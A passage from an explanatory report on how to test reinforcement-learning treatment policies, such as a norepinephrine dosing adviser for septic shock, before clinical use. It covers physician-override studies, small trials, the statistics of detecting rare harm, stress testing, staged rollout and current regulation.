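which is 0 for a doctor who ignores the advice and 1 for one who follows it completely. Influence did not differ significantly between safe and unsafe advice. After unsafe advice, physicians changed their vasopressor dose by 0.08 micrograms per kilogram per minute on average, compared with 0.01 after safe advice. The unsafe doses were further from what they had planned, so the same relative influence had a larger effect. In at least one of the cases, however, the physicians who moved towards the unsafe dose were mainly those who had asked for senior help.

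The screen showed four kinds of explanation, including the factors that had most influenced the advice, but they didn't seem to help much. Eye-tracking data from 19 of the physicians showed that they looked at the screen 37% more often when the advice was unsafe, but they didn't look more at the explanations or go back to the patient's chart. In half of the unsafe trials, the nurse tried up to three times to change the physician's mind. The nurse persuaded two junior doctors who had stopped a dangerous recommendation to accept it.

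### Why fewer errors might be caught in practice

The experiment made errors easy to catch in several ways. The researchers invented the advice and made the unsafe doses extreme, which they acknowledge could overestimate how often doctors stop such advice. In *Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour*, a companion paper, doctors who tried out the cases beforehand agreed with 93% of the safe and unsafe ratings. Doctors are most likely to stop errors that nearly every specialist recognises. The physicians were also under no time pressure and knew that nobody had yet tested the system prospectively. A third of the recommendations were unsafe, far more than in any system a hospital would consider using.

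If doctors stopped 66% of unsafe recommendations instead of 83%, the share reaching patients would double, from 17% to 34%.

A newer experiment used less obvious errors. Sivaraman, Levin and colleagues (2026), in *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions*, first evaluated an AI system on the records of 6,928 patients. Its recommendations improved on the original doctors' decisions overall but were significantly worse in complex cases. The team then gave 228 US critical care physicians six complex cases with this imperfect advice. Physicians who saw simple recommendations chose the best treatment 56.3% of the time, compared with 31.8% if they had always followed the advice.

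This is encouraging, because the physicians did not simply obey. Sivaraman and colleagues think that weak advice prompted them to reconsider the case. But the physicians still missed the best treatment in 44% of decisions. A November 2026 conference abstract on the same experiment reports that decisions shifted towards the advice, but that the advice had no significant effect on their overall quality. The study measured whether doctors chose the best treatment, and a second-best treatment is often safe, so these figures don't show how often doctors catch severe errors. They do suggest that doctors find it much harder to correct plausible advice than to reject an absurd dose.

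Trust could make this worse. A doctor who has seen hundreds of sensible recommendations has less reason to check the next one carefully, especially at the end of a night shift. Neither experiment can show how large this effect is, because each physician saw only six cases. Hagiwara, Fitch and Trapp (2026), in *Safety design guidelines for clinician–AI interaction in computer-aided diagnosis systems*, treat both automation bias and its opposite, the rejection of good advice, as hazards in their own right. They rate AMLAS as giving minimal attention to the interaction between people and AI. Under the AMLAS guidance, developers should consider automation bias when they decide what the model itself must guarantee, but the guidance offers little help in measuring it.

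Unlike the model, doctors can see the patient. A doctor treating the woman who was recovering from bypass surgery would probably have noticed the fluid in her lungs and refused to give her more fluid, even though the recommended dose was not extreme. Doctors are least likely to recognise a policy's errors when they lack the same information as the model, for example when nobody has diagnosed an uncommon heart condition.

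The order of decisions probably matters too. Physicians in the simulated ward had to choose their own doses before seeing the advice, which gave them something to compare it with. The workflow in the 2021 hazard analysis has the same step, but Jia and colleagues suggest dropping it once doctors trust the system. Doctors would then lose this safeguard just as they became less inclined to question the advice, and the 83% catch rate would no longer apply.

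## Trials in patients, and how many patients it takes to see rare harm

A trial in patients can reveal errors that records, simulators and lists of hazards all miss, including mistakes that arise from how doctors use a system, but few developers have run one. Of the 50 studies of offline reinforcement learning that Frost and colleagues reviewed, only three tested their policy on people. Those three trials had 36 patients in total, none of them critically ill.

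### Insulin, brain stimulation and exercise

The trial closest to the dosing problems in intensive care concerned insulin. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Optimized glycemic control of type 2 diabetes with reinforcement learning*, used the records of 12,981 hospital patients in China to train a dosing policy. They first trained a model to predict a patient's glucose, then trained the policy on those predictions. A second term in the training objective kept the policy's doses close to those that doctors had given. Specialists first compared the system's doses with doctors' doses on old cases. Endocrinologists at the bedside then reviewed 40 of its plans and used the ones they approved.

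In the trial, 16 patients received the policy's doses for up to five days. Physicians checked the doses twice a day and could reject them, but accepted 90.2%. Mean glucose fell from 11.1 to 8.6 mmol/L between the first and last day, and the time spent in the healthy range rose from 61% to 86%. Time below that range hardly changed, at 1.2% on the first day and 1.3% on the last. No patient had severe hypoglycaemia, which the team defined as a reading below 2.2 mmol/L or an episode in which the patient needed someone's help.

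The trial had no control group, and these patients were in hospital to get their glucose under control, so it would probably have fallen anyway. When the team planned the trial, they assumed that clinicians who adjust insulin in such patients lower mean glucose by 2.5 mmol/L, and the policy lowered it by the same amount. This is a good result for a first trial, but it suggests that the policy doses only about as well as doctors do.

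The trial also excluded pregnant women and people with ketoacidosis, severe oedema or planned surgery. These exclusions make sense in a first test, but they leave out patients for whom a wrong dose could be especially dangerous. The policy's reward has the same fault as the one in GLUCOSE, since it is −1 for any glucose below 70 mg/dL (3.9 mmol/L), however low. None of the 16 patients had a severe episode, so the trial can't show whether this matters.

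In *Offline Learning of Closed-Loop Deep Brain Stimulation Controllers for Parkinson Disease Treatment*, Gao, Feng and colleagues (2023) tested a policy on four patients with electrodes implanted in the brain. Standard devices send pulses of a fixed strength to reduce tremor and slowness. The policy adjusted the strength every two seconds, based on a brain signal that tends to rise when the disease is poorly controlled. Sessions lasted 5 to 20 minutes, and clinical experts supervised all of them. Two versions of the policy ran for a total of about 15 hours across the four patients.

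The policy used 20% to 55% less energy than fixed stimulation. On most symptom measures, the team found no significant difference and concluded that the policy was no worse. This is weak evidence, because with four patients even a fairly large difference could fail to reach significance. The team compared the controllers on five outcomes, which did not include adverse events.

The trial's design gives more reassurance about safety than its results do. The policy could choose any stimulation strength from zero up to the clinicians' usual setting. To collect early training data, the team let a controller choose strengths at random within set limits, so the data included doses that ordinary records would not contain. This kind of experiment is reasonable when a patient whose tremor returns can recover once the current is raised again. Gao and colleagues could also compare off-policy estimates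 with patients' actual outcomes. Their own method, which simulates each patient, generally ranked policies more accurately than importance sampling did.

In *Reinforcement Learning–Based Digital Therapeutic Intervention for Postprostatectomy Incontinence*, Fan, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested an app for men who leak urine after prostate surgery. The policy adjusts their pelvic-floor exercises and their schedules for drinking and urinating. Sixteen men used it for three months, and the median number of leaks fell from seven a day to four. This trial also had no control group. Eleven of the men had had surgery only one to three months earlier, and the condition often improves within a year, so natural recovery could explain much of the change.

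The app's reward depended on whether the men kept up with their training and whether its recommendations changed abruptly, but not on leaks. Clinicians reviewed recommendations when the system had low confidence in them, as happened with three of the 16 men. The paper gives no count of adverse events. Mistakes by this app are unlikely to kill anyone, so even a perfect safety record would be little evidence that policies that set doses of dangerous drugs are safe.

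### Newer trials

A later trial compared AI insulin dosing with dosing by senior endocrinologists in hospital patients with type 2 diabetes. Its report, *Real-Time AI-Assisted Insulin Titration System for Glucose Control* (2025), describes no severe glycaemic events. *Clinical Effectiveness, Safety, and Implementation of Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Insulin Management Systems* (2026), a review of randomised trials, reports that over five days patients spent 76.4% of the time in the healthy glucose range with the system and 73.6% with the endocrinologists. The 95% confidence interval for the difference ran from −2.7 to 8.0 percentage points, enough to show that the system was not much worse. The review calls the system machine-learning-driven, which does not necessarily mean reinforcement learning, so this may not be a fourth trial of the kind Frost and colleagues counted.

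Researchers have also begun trials of systems that keep learning during use, in areas where a bad choice does little harm, such as deciding when to send people prompts about dental care. The REINFORCE trial used reinforcement learning to tailor text messages that encourage people with diabetes to take their medicines. The team designed the trial to detect a 10% difference in how reliably patients took their medicines. *The impact of using reinforcement learning to personalize communication on medication adherence* reports that this reliability varied more between patients than expected. The trial was therefore less able to detect a benefit than planned.

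A Boston trial has the riskier goal of reducing the use of drugs that may be inappropriate for a patient. It compares a personalised intervention based on reinforcement learning with usual care. PlainTrial, a website that lists registered trials, gives a target of 70 participants and an expected end date of May 2026. The main outcome is whether the prescriber stops the drug or orders a gradual dose reduction. This outcome doesn't measure what happens to the patient afterwards.

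### Randomised trials in intensive care

Evidence from intensive care is more extensive but less directly relevant. In *Artificial intelligence and computerized decision support in adult intensive care*, Munoz, Fernandez-Araujo and Ruiz-Cacho (2026) searched for randomised trials of any computer system meant to influence decisions in real time, and found ten, with about 100,000 patients. Five tested AI and five other decision-support software. Eight trials improved some part of the process of care, such as how early staff noticed a patient getting worse. Only two reported fewer deaths, one with a model that predicts sepsis and the other with an early-warning system. Predicting deterioration is a different task from choosing a dose, so these two results are weak support for a treatment policy.

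Some systems do harm after passing tests on old data. Festor and colleagues cite an alert for acute kidney injury that performed well on past records but then worsened outcomes in some hospitals. The alert did not use reinforcement learning or choose treatments. An alert affects patients only through how staff respond to it. Past records can't show how staff will respond to a new alert, or to a new policy that recommends doses.

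### When a trial sees no harm

Suppose a policy causes a severe error in a proportion p of patients, and that staff always recognise the error when it happens. The chance that a trial of n patients sees none is (1 − p)ⁿ. To find the highest error rate that is still plausible at 95% confidence, set this chance to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is almost exactly −3. Statisticians call this estimate the *rule of three*. It slightly overestimates the limit for very small trials. For the 16 patients in the insulin trial it gives 19%, while the exact limit is 17%. A trial of this size with no severe episodes is therefore compatible with a policy that causes them in about one in six patients.

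Ruling out a severe error rate of 1 in 1,000 takes about 3,000 patients with no severe error, and ruling out 1 in 10,000 takes about 30,000. Developers should plan for more, because a policy with a true rate of 1 in 2,000, half the first limit, still has a 78% chance of at least one severe error in 3,000 patients. After one error in n patients, the upper limit on the rate is about 4.7/n, so the trial would need about 4,700 patients to rule out 1 in 1,000.

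These numbers apply only to the policy that the trial tested. If developers retrain it afterwards, the new version has not been tested in any patients. A policy that keeps learning during the trial is a harder case, because the last patient is treated under a different policy than the first. Munoz and colleagues found that trial reports often gave incomplete information about the software version, which makes it hard to tell whether old results apply to a current product. The numbers also don't apply to the kinds of patients the trial excluded.

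Supervision also makes rare harm harder to detect. In the simulated ward, doctors stopped 83% of unsafe recommendations. If they did as well in a real trial, a policy that recommended a severe error for one patient in 1,000 would harm only about one in 6,000. A trial of 3,000 patients would then have a 60% chance of seeing no harm. The hospital might conclude that the policy needed less supervision, and the rate of harm could then rise as much as sixfold. Counting dangerous recommendations that doctors rejected, as well as those that reached patients, would avoid this mistake. In the insulin trial, for example, researchers could look for severe errors first among the tenth of recommendations that doctors rejected.

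### When the harm is one more death

The rule of three doesn't help when staff can't recognise the harm. If a patient's glucose falls to 1.5 mmol/L soon after a large dose of insulin, the cause is obvious, but staff usually can't tell whether treatment contributed to a death in septic shock. To detect extra deaths of this kind, a trial has to assign patients at random to the policy or to usual care and compare the death rates.

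When many patients die of their illness, a trial can't detect a few extra deaths caused by the policy, because the total varies by chance. Among 3,000 patients with 20% mortality, the expected number of deaths is 600, with a standard deviation of 22. If the policy killed one more patient per 1,000, the expected number would rise by only 3, to 603.

The usual formula for the number of patients in each arm is

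n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

where p₁ is mortality under usual care and p₂ is mortality under the policy. The value 1.96 corresponds to a two-sided test at the 5% level. The value 0.84 gives the trial 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting the difference if it exists. With mortality at 20% and 20.1%, the calculation is

n = 7.84 × (0.1600 + 0.1606) / 0.001² ≈ 2.5 million

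The required size falls quickly as the harm grows, because doubling the difference cuts the number of patients to about a quarter.

| Extra deaths per 1,000 patients | Patients needed in each arm |
|---|---|
| 1 | 2,500,000 |
| 5 | 101,000 |
| 10 | 25,600 |
| 20 | 6,500 |
| 50 | 1,090 |

A trial would need five million patients to detect one extra death per 1,000. The ten trials in the intensive-care review together included about 2% of that number. Sepsis affects up to 50 million people a year worldwide, according to Festor and colleagues, so the trial would have to enrol a tenth of them. Showing that a harmless policy adds less than one death per 1,000 would take about as many patients.

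### Average benefit and hidden harm

Trials of a feasible size can detect large differences in outcomes. A trial with about 6,000 patients in each arm could show whether a sepsis policy lowers mortality from 20% to 18%. The OVISS analysis of patient records did not settle this kind of question. A trial of that size would also show how often doctors overrule the policy and would probably reveal any recognisable harm that affects more than one patient in 2,000.

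A policy could still pass a trial even if it kills most patients with a particular condition. The policy described earlier lowers overall mortality from 20% to 18.36% but kills 90% of patients with an uncommon heart condition. A trial would need about 9,000 patients per arm to detect the overall benefit. It would count as a success even though about 41 of the roughly 45 people with the condition in the policy arm would die, compared with about nine of 45 under usual care.

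If the investigators had recorded the condition and planned a separate comparison of the patients who had it, ten such patients in each arm would give 80% power to detect the difference. Without that comparison, the trial would have to detect the harm in overall mortality. If the policy made no difference to other patients, the extra deaths among those with the condition would raise overall mortality by only 3.5 per 1,000, and the trial would need about 206,000 patients in each arm to detect the increase.

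Searching every possible subgroup after the trial is less reliable than knowing which one to check. If the treatment were harmless in all of 200 subgroups, about ten would still show a significant difference by chance at the 5% level. Once investigators suspect that a treatment kills nine in ten patients of a certain kind, they can't ethically assign such patients to it. They have to look for these patients before the trial begins, using hazard analysis and simulation, and keep the policy from treating them.

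## What robustness testing before clinical use would have to include

A trial of feasible size can miss an error that kills one patient in several thousand, so developers have to look for such errors before the trial begins. For example, a company might want to sell software that recommends a norepinephrine dose every hour for adults with septic shock. The software learned its policy from old patient records, and a doctor decides whether to give each dose.

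The company has already marked the doses its data can't support, checked its estimates for confounding, kept the true timing of the records and counted how often the policy chooses a decision on an expert hazard list. It still has to find out what happens when patients, equipment and staff differ from those in the data. This requires a stated limit on harm, which here is one severe error in 1,000 patients, including errors that a doctor catches. This number and the other thresholds below are illustrative, and a real company would have to agree on them with clinicians, patients and regulators.

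### Where the adviser may give advice

A learned policy produces a dose for any set of numbers, including those of a patient unlike anyone in its training data. A written *operating range* lists the conditions under which the software may show that dose. For this adviser, the list might be:

- The patient is an adult in septic shock who has already received the initial fluids.
- A sensor in an artery measures blood pressure continuously, and the latest reading is less than five minutes old.
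- The records contain at least 50 similar patients who received the recommended dose.
- The patient has no recent brain haemorrhage, no known severe heart-valve disease and no decision to limit treatment.

If any condition fails, the software shows no dose and hands over to the clinician. In *Technical Considerations for Medical Devices with Physiologic Closed-Loop Control Technology* (2023), the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) recommends similar safeguards for devices that adjust treatment automatically, including criteria for starting automatic treatment, clear information for staff when it ends, and a *fallback mode* for faults. Because a sudden cut in norepinephrine is hazardous, the infusion should continue at its last dose while the screen shows which condition failed and the recent doses and blood pressures.

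To test the range, the company could run the adviser on 3,000 recorded or simulated patients who fall just outside it, spread across all the conditions. The adviser passes if it shows no dose for any of them, which rules out a failure rate above about 1 in 1,000 for cases like these. An adviser that never gave advice to anyone would also pass this test, so the adviser must also show a dose in at least 90% of the hours when patients are within the range.

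The hand-over from software to doctor needs its own test with staff in a simulated ward. Patients will often leave the range because they are getting worse, so the doctor has to take over at a difficult moment, perhaps after weeks of following the software. The FDA's guidance lists loss of situational awareness and loss of skill among the hazards of automation. A reasonable criterion is that staff notice the hand-over and choose a safe dose within five minutes.

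An operating range can exclude only conditions that someone has recorded. A patient with an undiagnosed heart condition would still be inside it.

### Missing, late and wrong measurements

A *perturbation test* changes the adviser's inputs on purpose and measures how the recommended dose responds. The company could replay the records of 1,000 patients with faults like these:

| Fault | Example | Required response |
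|---|---|---|
| Missing value | A lactate result never arrives | Nearly the same dose, or hand-over |
| Delay | The blood-pressure feed freezes for 20 minutes | Hand-over after five minutes |
| Sensor error | The pressure sensor is 20 cm too high, so every reading is about 15 mm Hg too low | Comparison with an arm-cuff reading, then hand-over |
| Entry error | A nurse enters a weight of 154 pounds as 154 kilograms | A request to confirm the weight |
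| Delivery error | The pump gives less drug than the chart shows | Hand-over |

The sensor error is dangerous because it makes a patient's true pressure of 70 read as 55, and an adviser that acts on that reading will raise the dose. The adviser passes if no fault raises the recommended dose by more than 0.05 micrograms per kilogram per minute without a hand-over.

Testing for stability isn't enough, because a policy that ignores blood pressure would pass every stability test on blood pressure. The company also has to test changes that should alter the recommendation. If a patient's pressure falls from 65 to 50 and the other measurements change to match, the recommended dose should rise. Ren and Liao ran a test of this kind with rising lactate and found a policy that moved the dose the wrong way.

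Testing every combination of faults soon becomes impractical. With 48 inputs, as in the AI Clinician, and three possible faults for each, there are 144 single faults, 10,152 pairs and 466,992 triples. These totals are for one moment in one patient's treatment, and a dangerous sequence may develop over many hours.

### Searching for the most likely failure

*Adaptive stress testing* uses reinforcement learning to search for dangerous sequences. Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues (2018), in *Adaptive Stress Testing*, applied it to prototypes of ACAS X, a system that warns pilots of possible collisions. In a medical version, a second program, the *adversary*, would control the simulated ward. It would decide when a sensor slips, a patient bleeds or a nurse makes an entry error. The search would work like this:

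1. The adversary chooses a disturbance for the next hour, which may be none.
2. The adviser recommends a dose, and the simulator calculates the patient's response.
3. The adversary receives the logarithm of the disturbance's probability as its reward, so unlikely events cost it more.
4. The run continues until the adviser makes a severe error or the time is up.
5. If there was no error, the adversary receives a penalty that grows with the distance from one, such as the gap between the highest recommended dose and a dangerous dose.
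6. The adversary uses the total to choose better disturbances in the next run.

Adding the logarithms of probabilities is equivalent to multiplying the probabilities, so the failure with the highest total is also the most probable one. Finding the most probable failure is useful because almost any system fails if enough goes wrong at once, and a list of very unlikely coincidences would be of little use to the company.

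Suppose 1% of pressure readings are falsely low, independently of each other, and staff enter the weight in pounds for one patient in 100,000. The adviser gives a severe overdose after a weight error or after three false readings in a row. The weight error scores ln(0.00001) = −11.5, and the three false readings score 3 × ln(0.01) = −13.8. The adversary therefore finds the weight error first, if the search works well. Once the company adds a check on weight, a second search finds the false readings.

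The penalty for a run without an error has to be large. If the adviser came within 0.1 micrograms of a dangerous dose and the penalty was only 0.1, the run would score better than either failure, and the adversary would produce near misses instead of failures. Lee and colleagues explain that a large enough gap in score between runs with and without a failure makes the search find a failure first and then look for more likely ones.

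The method works without access to the policy's internal workings. Lee and colleagues received the collision software as a compiled program with a hidden internal state and steered the simulation by choosing the seeds of its random-number generator. A hospital or independent laboratory could test a company's adviser in the same way.

Several variants would be useful in medicine. The original method counts all failures equally, so it can find a likely but mild overdose and miss a rarer lethal one. *Adaptive Stress Testing of Trajectory Predictions in Flight Management Systems* (2020) changes the reward to count severity as well as likelihood. *Adaptive Failure Search Using Critical States from Domain Experts* (2023) helps the search by using situations that experts consider critical, and the clinicians' hazard scenarios could be used in the same way. A *differential* version runs two systems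 and searches for cases where only one fails. Lee and colleagues used it to compare ACAS X with its predecessor. The company could use it to find patients whom a retrained adviser would harm but the previous version would not.

A search that finds no failure doesn't prove that none exists. When a search does find failures, it returns individual sequences, but the company needs to know how often the adviser will fail overall.

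### Estimating a rare failure rate

*Importance sampling*, the weighting method that evaluators use on patient records, can also estimate rare failure rates in a simulator. The testers make disturbances more common than they really are, then count each failure for less:

failure rate ≈ (1/n) × Σ f × (p/q)

Here n is the number of runs, and f is 1 if a run ends in a severe error and 0 otherwise. The probability of that run's disturbances is p under realistic conditions and q under the altered ones.

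Suppose the company has fixed the weight problem and, for simplicity, each simulated patient has only three hourly pressure readings. The adviser fails if all three are falsely low, so its true failure rate in the simulator is 0.01³, or one in a million.

| | Plain random simulation | Importance sampling |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that a reading is false | 1% | 50% |
| Chance that a run ends in failure | 0.0001% | 12.5% |
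| Weight of each failure | 1 | (0.01/0.5)³ = 0.000008 |
| Expected failures in 1,000 runs | 0.001 | 125 |
| Runs needed for a standard error of about 8% | 143 million | 1,000 |

Multiplying 12.5% by 0.000008 gives one in a million again, so the estimate is correct on average. This method needs far fewer runs, but it depends on knowing which disturbances to make more common. If the company had skipped the stress test and never found the weight error, the true rate would be 11 in a million. A thousand runs with extra false readings would have only a 1% chance of including a weight error, so the estimate would nearly always be close to one in a million, with an equally small calculated margin of error.

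Errors in the simulator carry straight into the result, and sequences of events magnify them:

- If 2% of real readings are falsely low instead of 1%, the failure rate is 0.02³, or 8 in a million.
- If real patients come to serious harm after two false readings in a row instead of three, the rate is about 200 in a million.
- If a displaced sensor tends to stay displaced, so that 80% of false readings are followed by another, the rate is 0.01 × 0.8 × 0.8, or 6,400 in a million.

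In the last case, the share of false readings is still 1%, but the adviser fails for one patient in 156. Lee and colleagues assume that disturbances are independent over time, and the simulator in this example is built the same way. More runs would make its estimate of the failure rate more precise but would not correct the error, so testers should model a displaced sensor as a single event that lasts for hours.

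The pass criterion should therefore apply to the worst plausible version of the simulator. The company might require a combined failure rate below 1 in 10,000 for all the failures it knows about, which would leave most of the 1 in 1,000 limit for unknown failures. When the simulator includes sensors that stay displaced, the adviser fails this test until someone adds a check against the arm cuff.

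A suitable simulator may be the hardest part to obtain. *Assuring the safety of AI-based clinical decision support systems* notes that sepsis has no high-performance simulation environment for exploring safety limits. The FDA's closed-loop guidance recommends checking a patient model against data not used to build it and measuring how uncertainty in the model affects the results. Such validation seems achievable for the response of blood pressure to norepinephrine over minutes, but it is much harder for bowel damage or death several days later, so a search for failures will mostly find immediate harms.

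### Running silently on a real ward

In *silent running*, the adviser receives live data and records its advice, but nobody treating the patient can see that advice. This can reveal faults that don't show up in old records, such as laboratory results that arrive an hour late or drug labels that differ between hospitals. It also shows whether the local patients fall within the operating range.

Independent doctors would review every hazard scenario, every large disagreement with the treating team and a random sample of the rest. They should judge both the adviser's dose and the clinicians' dose, without knowing which is which, so that the hospital also learns the severe error rate of its current care. The adviser passes if the reviewers find no severe errors in 3,000 patients. That would take six years in one hospital with 500 sepsis patients a year, or six months across 12 such hospitals.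 If the reviewers recognise only 80% of severe errors, finding none in 3,000 patients rules out a rate above 1 in 800, and the company needs 3,750 patients to rule out a rate above 1 in 1,000.

Silent running can't show how doctors would respond to the advice or what would happen if they followed it. Suppose the policy recommends twice the dose that the doctor gives. Its next recommendation, an hour later, is for a patient who received the doctor's dose. The test therefore checks many single decisions but never a whole course of treatment under the policy.

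### Introducing it in stages, with a way to stop

Once doctors can see the advice, the company needs to limit how many patients a bad policy can affect. It could begin with 300 patients in a few well-staffed units, where a senior doctor chooses a dose before seeing the recommendation. A second stage could cover 3,000 patients on ordinary shifts, ideally in a randomised trial.

The *stopping rule* should be written down before the first patient enters. A simple rule is to pause and investigate after any severe recommendation, whether or not a doctor rejects it. In the first stage, the chance of a pause is 95% if the true rate of severe recommendations is 1 in 100, but only 3% if it is 1 in 10,000. In the second stage, the chance is 95% if the rate is 1 in 1,000, and about a quarter if it is 1 in 10,000. Because even an adviser with that low a rate could be paused, a pause should not lead to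 automatic withdrawal.

These calculations assume that staff recognise every severe recommendation, so they don't apply to extra deaths that look like ordinary deaths from sepsis.

Monitoring has to continue after general release, because patients, equipment and treatment guidelines change. The FDA's closed-loop guidance recommends logging the device's inputs, settings and mode changes, and the number of times clinicians intervene. Hospitals should pool these logs, because an error that occurs once every two years at each of 100 hospitals could produce nearly one report a week in a shared register.

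Hospitals should rehearse withdrawing the advisory software as well as have a written plan for it. In a drill, each hospital should be able to switch off the software at every bed within ten minutes, with all infusions still running and doctors ready to set doses themselves. Someone on every shift must have the authority to switch it off. Monitoring cannot protect patients who are harmed before the first report, and it will miss harms that nobody connects with the software.

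### Putting the evidence into a safety case

The company can bring these results together in a safety case, as AMLAS recommends, and link each hazard to the evidence that it is under control. The main claim might be that, in adult intensive care units with continuous pressure monitoring, the adviser recommends a severe error for fewer than 1 in 1,000 patients. Each hazard then needs its own argument. For a displaced pressure sensor, it could read as follows:

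- *Claim:* a falsely low reading doesn't lead to a severe overdose.
- *Argument:* the adviser compares the sensor with an arm cuff every hour and hands over if they differ by more than 10 mm Hg.
- *Evidence:* the perturbation tests, the failure search and the logs from silent running.
- *Assumption:* staff take a cuff reading every hour.
- *Remaining doubt:* cuff readings can be inaccurate in severe shock.

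Writing the assumption down lets a nurse point out that the unit takes cuff readings only every four hours. Habli and colleagues cite the Health Foundation, a British charity, for the view that documenting a safety case exposes such assumptions. The hazard test of the AI Clinician included a table with a similar structure, which listed each dangerous scenario's possible harm, the change made to the model, the new evidence and the remaining uncertainty, such as the lack of an agreed threshold for low blood pressure.

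Multiplying the software's failure rate by the doctor's gives the risk of harm only if the conditions that make the software fail don't also make the doctor more likely to miss the error. If the software fails for 1 patient in 10,000 and doctors stop 83% of unsafe recommendations, as in the simulated ward, the calculation gives a risk of about 1 in 59,000. It clearly doesn't work for a displaced sensor, because the doctor also sees the low pressure reading and may well agree with the higher dose.

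Habli and colleagues describe a related problem with calling a system "only advisory". The advice adds little if doctors work out every dose themselves, but if they accept it without checking, they no longer protect the patient. The safety case therefore has to cover the doctor and the software together. It also has to be updated after release, because the software alters how doctors work and may invalidate the original assumptions.

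### What regulators require as of late 2026

American law excludes advisory software from the definition of a medical device only if it meets four criteria. The software must not analyse medical images, signals or patterns of measurements. It must work with medical information, support a health professional's decisions, and let the professional independently review the basis for its advice. The FDA explains how it interprets these criteria in its non-binding guidance, *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026).

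The norepinephrine adviser would almost certainly count as a device, because the FDA treats hourly oxygen and heart-rate readings as a pattern and doubts that doctors have time to review the basis of advice on urgent decisions. Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) notes that the agency left "time critical" undefined, but dosing a patient in shock clearly qualifies. A wrong choice of intravenous fluid can also kill, yet the FDA's examples of software outside device regulation include software that reads a hospital patient's daily blood tests and suggests several fluid options, provided that doctors can review the basis for the advice.

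As a device, the adviser would have to meet binding rules on quality management and, in most cases, obtain FDA authorisation before sale. The closed-loop guidance, which covers systems that adjust vasopressors automatically, has the most relevant advice on testing. It recommends much of the programme above, including limits on the dose and on how fast the dose changes, tests with faulty sensors, and stress tests under worst-case conditions. If safety depends on a person stepping in, the manufacturer should provide test results showing that people do so reliably. But the guidance isn't binding, doesn't cover software that only advises, and gives no specific recommendations for machine learning or clinical trial design.

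Since December 2022, US law has allowed the FDA to authorise a plan for future changes, such as retraining, which the manufacturer can then make without a new application. FDA guidance recommends that the plan describe each change, how the manufacturer will test it and what risks it brings. For a dosing policy, the plan should include the failure search and the hazard tests for every new version, because retraining can introduce a lethal error while improving average outcomes.

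The European Union's binding Medical Device Regulation is stricter about software that gives advice. It puts such software in the highest risk class if decisions based on it could cause death or irreversible harm, along with closed-loop treatment systems. An independent body must therefore assess the product before sale, whether it gives advice or controls treatment directly.

The EU's AI Act adds requirements for high-risk systems, including risk management, event logs, human oversight and resilience to faults. An amendment that came into force on 27 July 2026 (Lewis Silkin, *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today*, 2026) postpones these obligations for AI in regulated products to 2 August 2028 (Cuatrecasas, *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*). Medical devices received no exemption and will have to meet both the AI Act and medical device rules (Taylor Wessing, *AI-enabled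 medical devices and IVDs confirmed as high risk*). That could still change, because a separate proposal would take AI medical devices out of the high-risk framework. DQS's *The "Stop-the-Clock" Mechanism Takes Shape* described this proposal while the amendment was under negotiation.

In Great Britain, the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency enforces the Medical Devices Regulations 2002. Since June 2025, an amendment has given manufacturers more detailed duties to monitor their devices after sale and report serious incidents. In England, the NHS standard DCB0129 has long required makers of health software to write a clinical safety case and keep a hazard log.

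Neither the American nor the European rules set a maximum rate of severe errors for a dosing policy. A company could therefore do every kind of test regulators ask for and still choose a limit that is too lenient, or a simulator that makes its product look safe.

### The cost of waiting

Testing can also lead to more deaths if it delays a treatment that works. Suppose an adviser would cut sepsis mortality from 20% to 18% in 100 hospitals that together treat 50,000 sepsis patients a year. Each six-month delay would then result in 500 more deaths. Current care isn't safe either. Doctors are sometimes tired or distracted, and Habli and colleagues mention *clinical inertia*, the tendency to leave a treatment unchanged as the patient's condition changes. An adviser that made one severe error per 1,000 patients could still be an improvement if it prevented three other severe errors.

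Regulators and industry have both argued for lighter rules. Gonzalez and Newberger's *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood* (2026) reports that the FDA commissioner, Marty Makary, spoke of wanting to "cut unnecessary regulation" when the agency revised its decision-support guidance in January 2026. It also notes that the agency made more than minor changes without asking for public comment. The day after the revision, the FDA withdrew its guidance on the clinical evaluation of medical software, according to Sheppard Mullin's *"Deregulation" on the Menu* (2026). In Europe, the industry association MedTech Europe argues in its *News AI Digital Health Newsletter* that applying the AI Act on top of the device rules adds complexity and may slow patients' access without making devices safer.

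Duplicate paperwork is a reasonable complaint but a weak argument against testing for lethal doses. The estimate of 500 lives also assumes that the adviser works. If only one candidate in ten cut mortality by 2 percentage points and the other nine raised it by 0.5 points, releasing a randomly chosen candidate would add 0.25 points on average, or 125 deaths a year among the same 50,000 patients. These figures are invented, but the published estimates of benefit are too unreliable to rule them out.

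Companies can shorten the delay without skipping the tests. Replaying records with faults added and searching a simulator for failures may take weeks once the simulator exists, and hospitals can share the silent running. A company could also start with a narrow adviser that recommends only small changes within the range of doses clinicians already use. It would have fewer ways to fail and could reach patients sooner, but it would probably save fewer lives than a bolder policy that worked.
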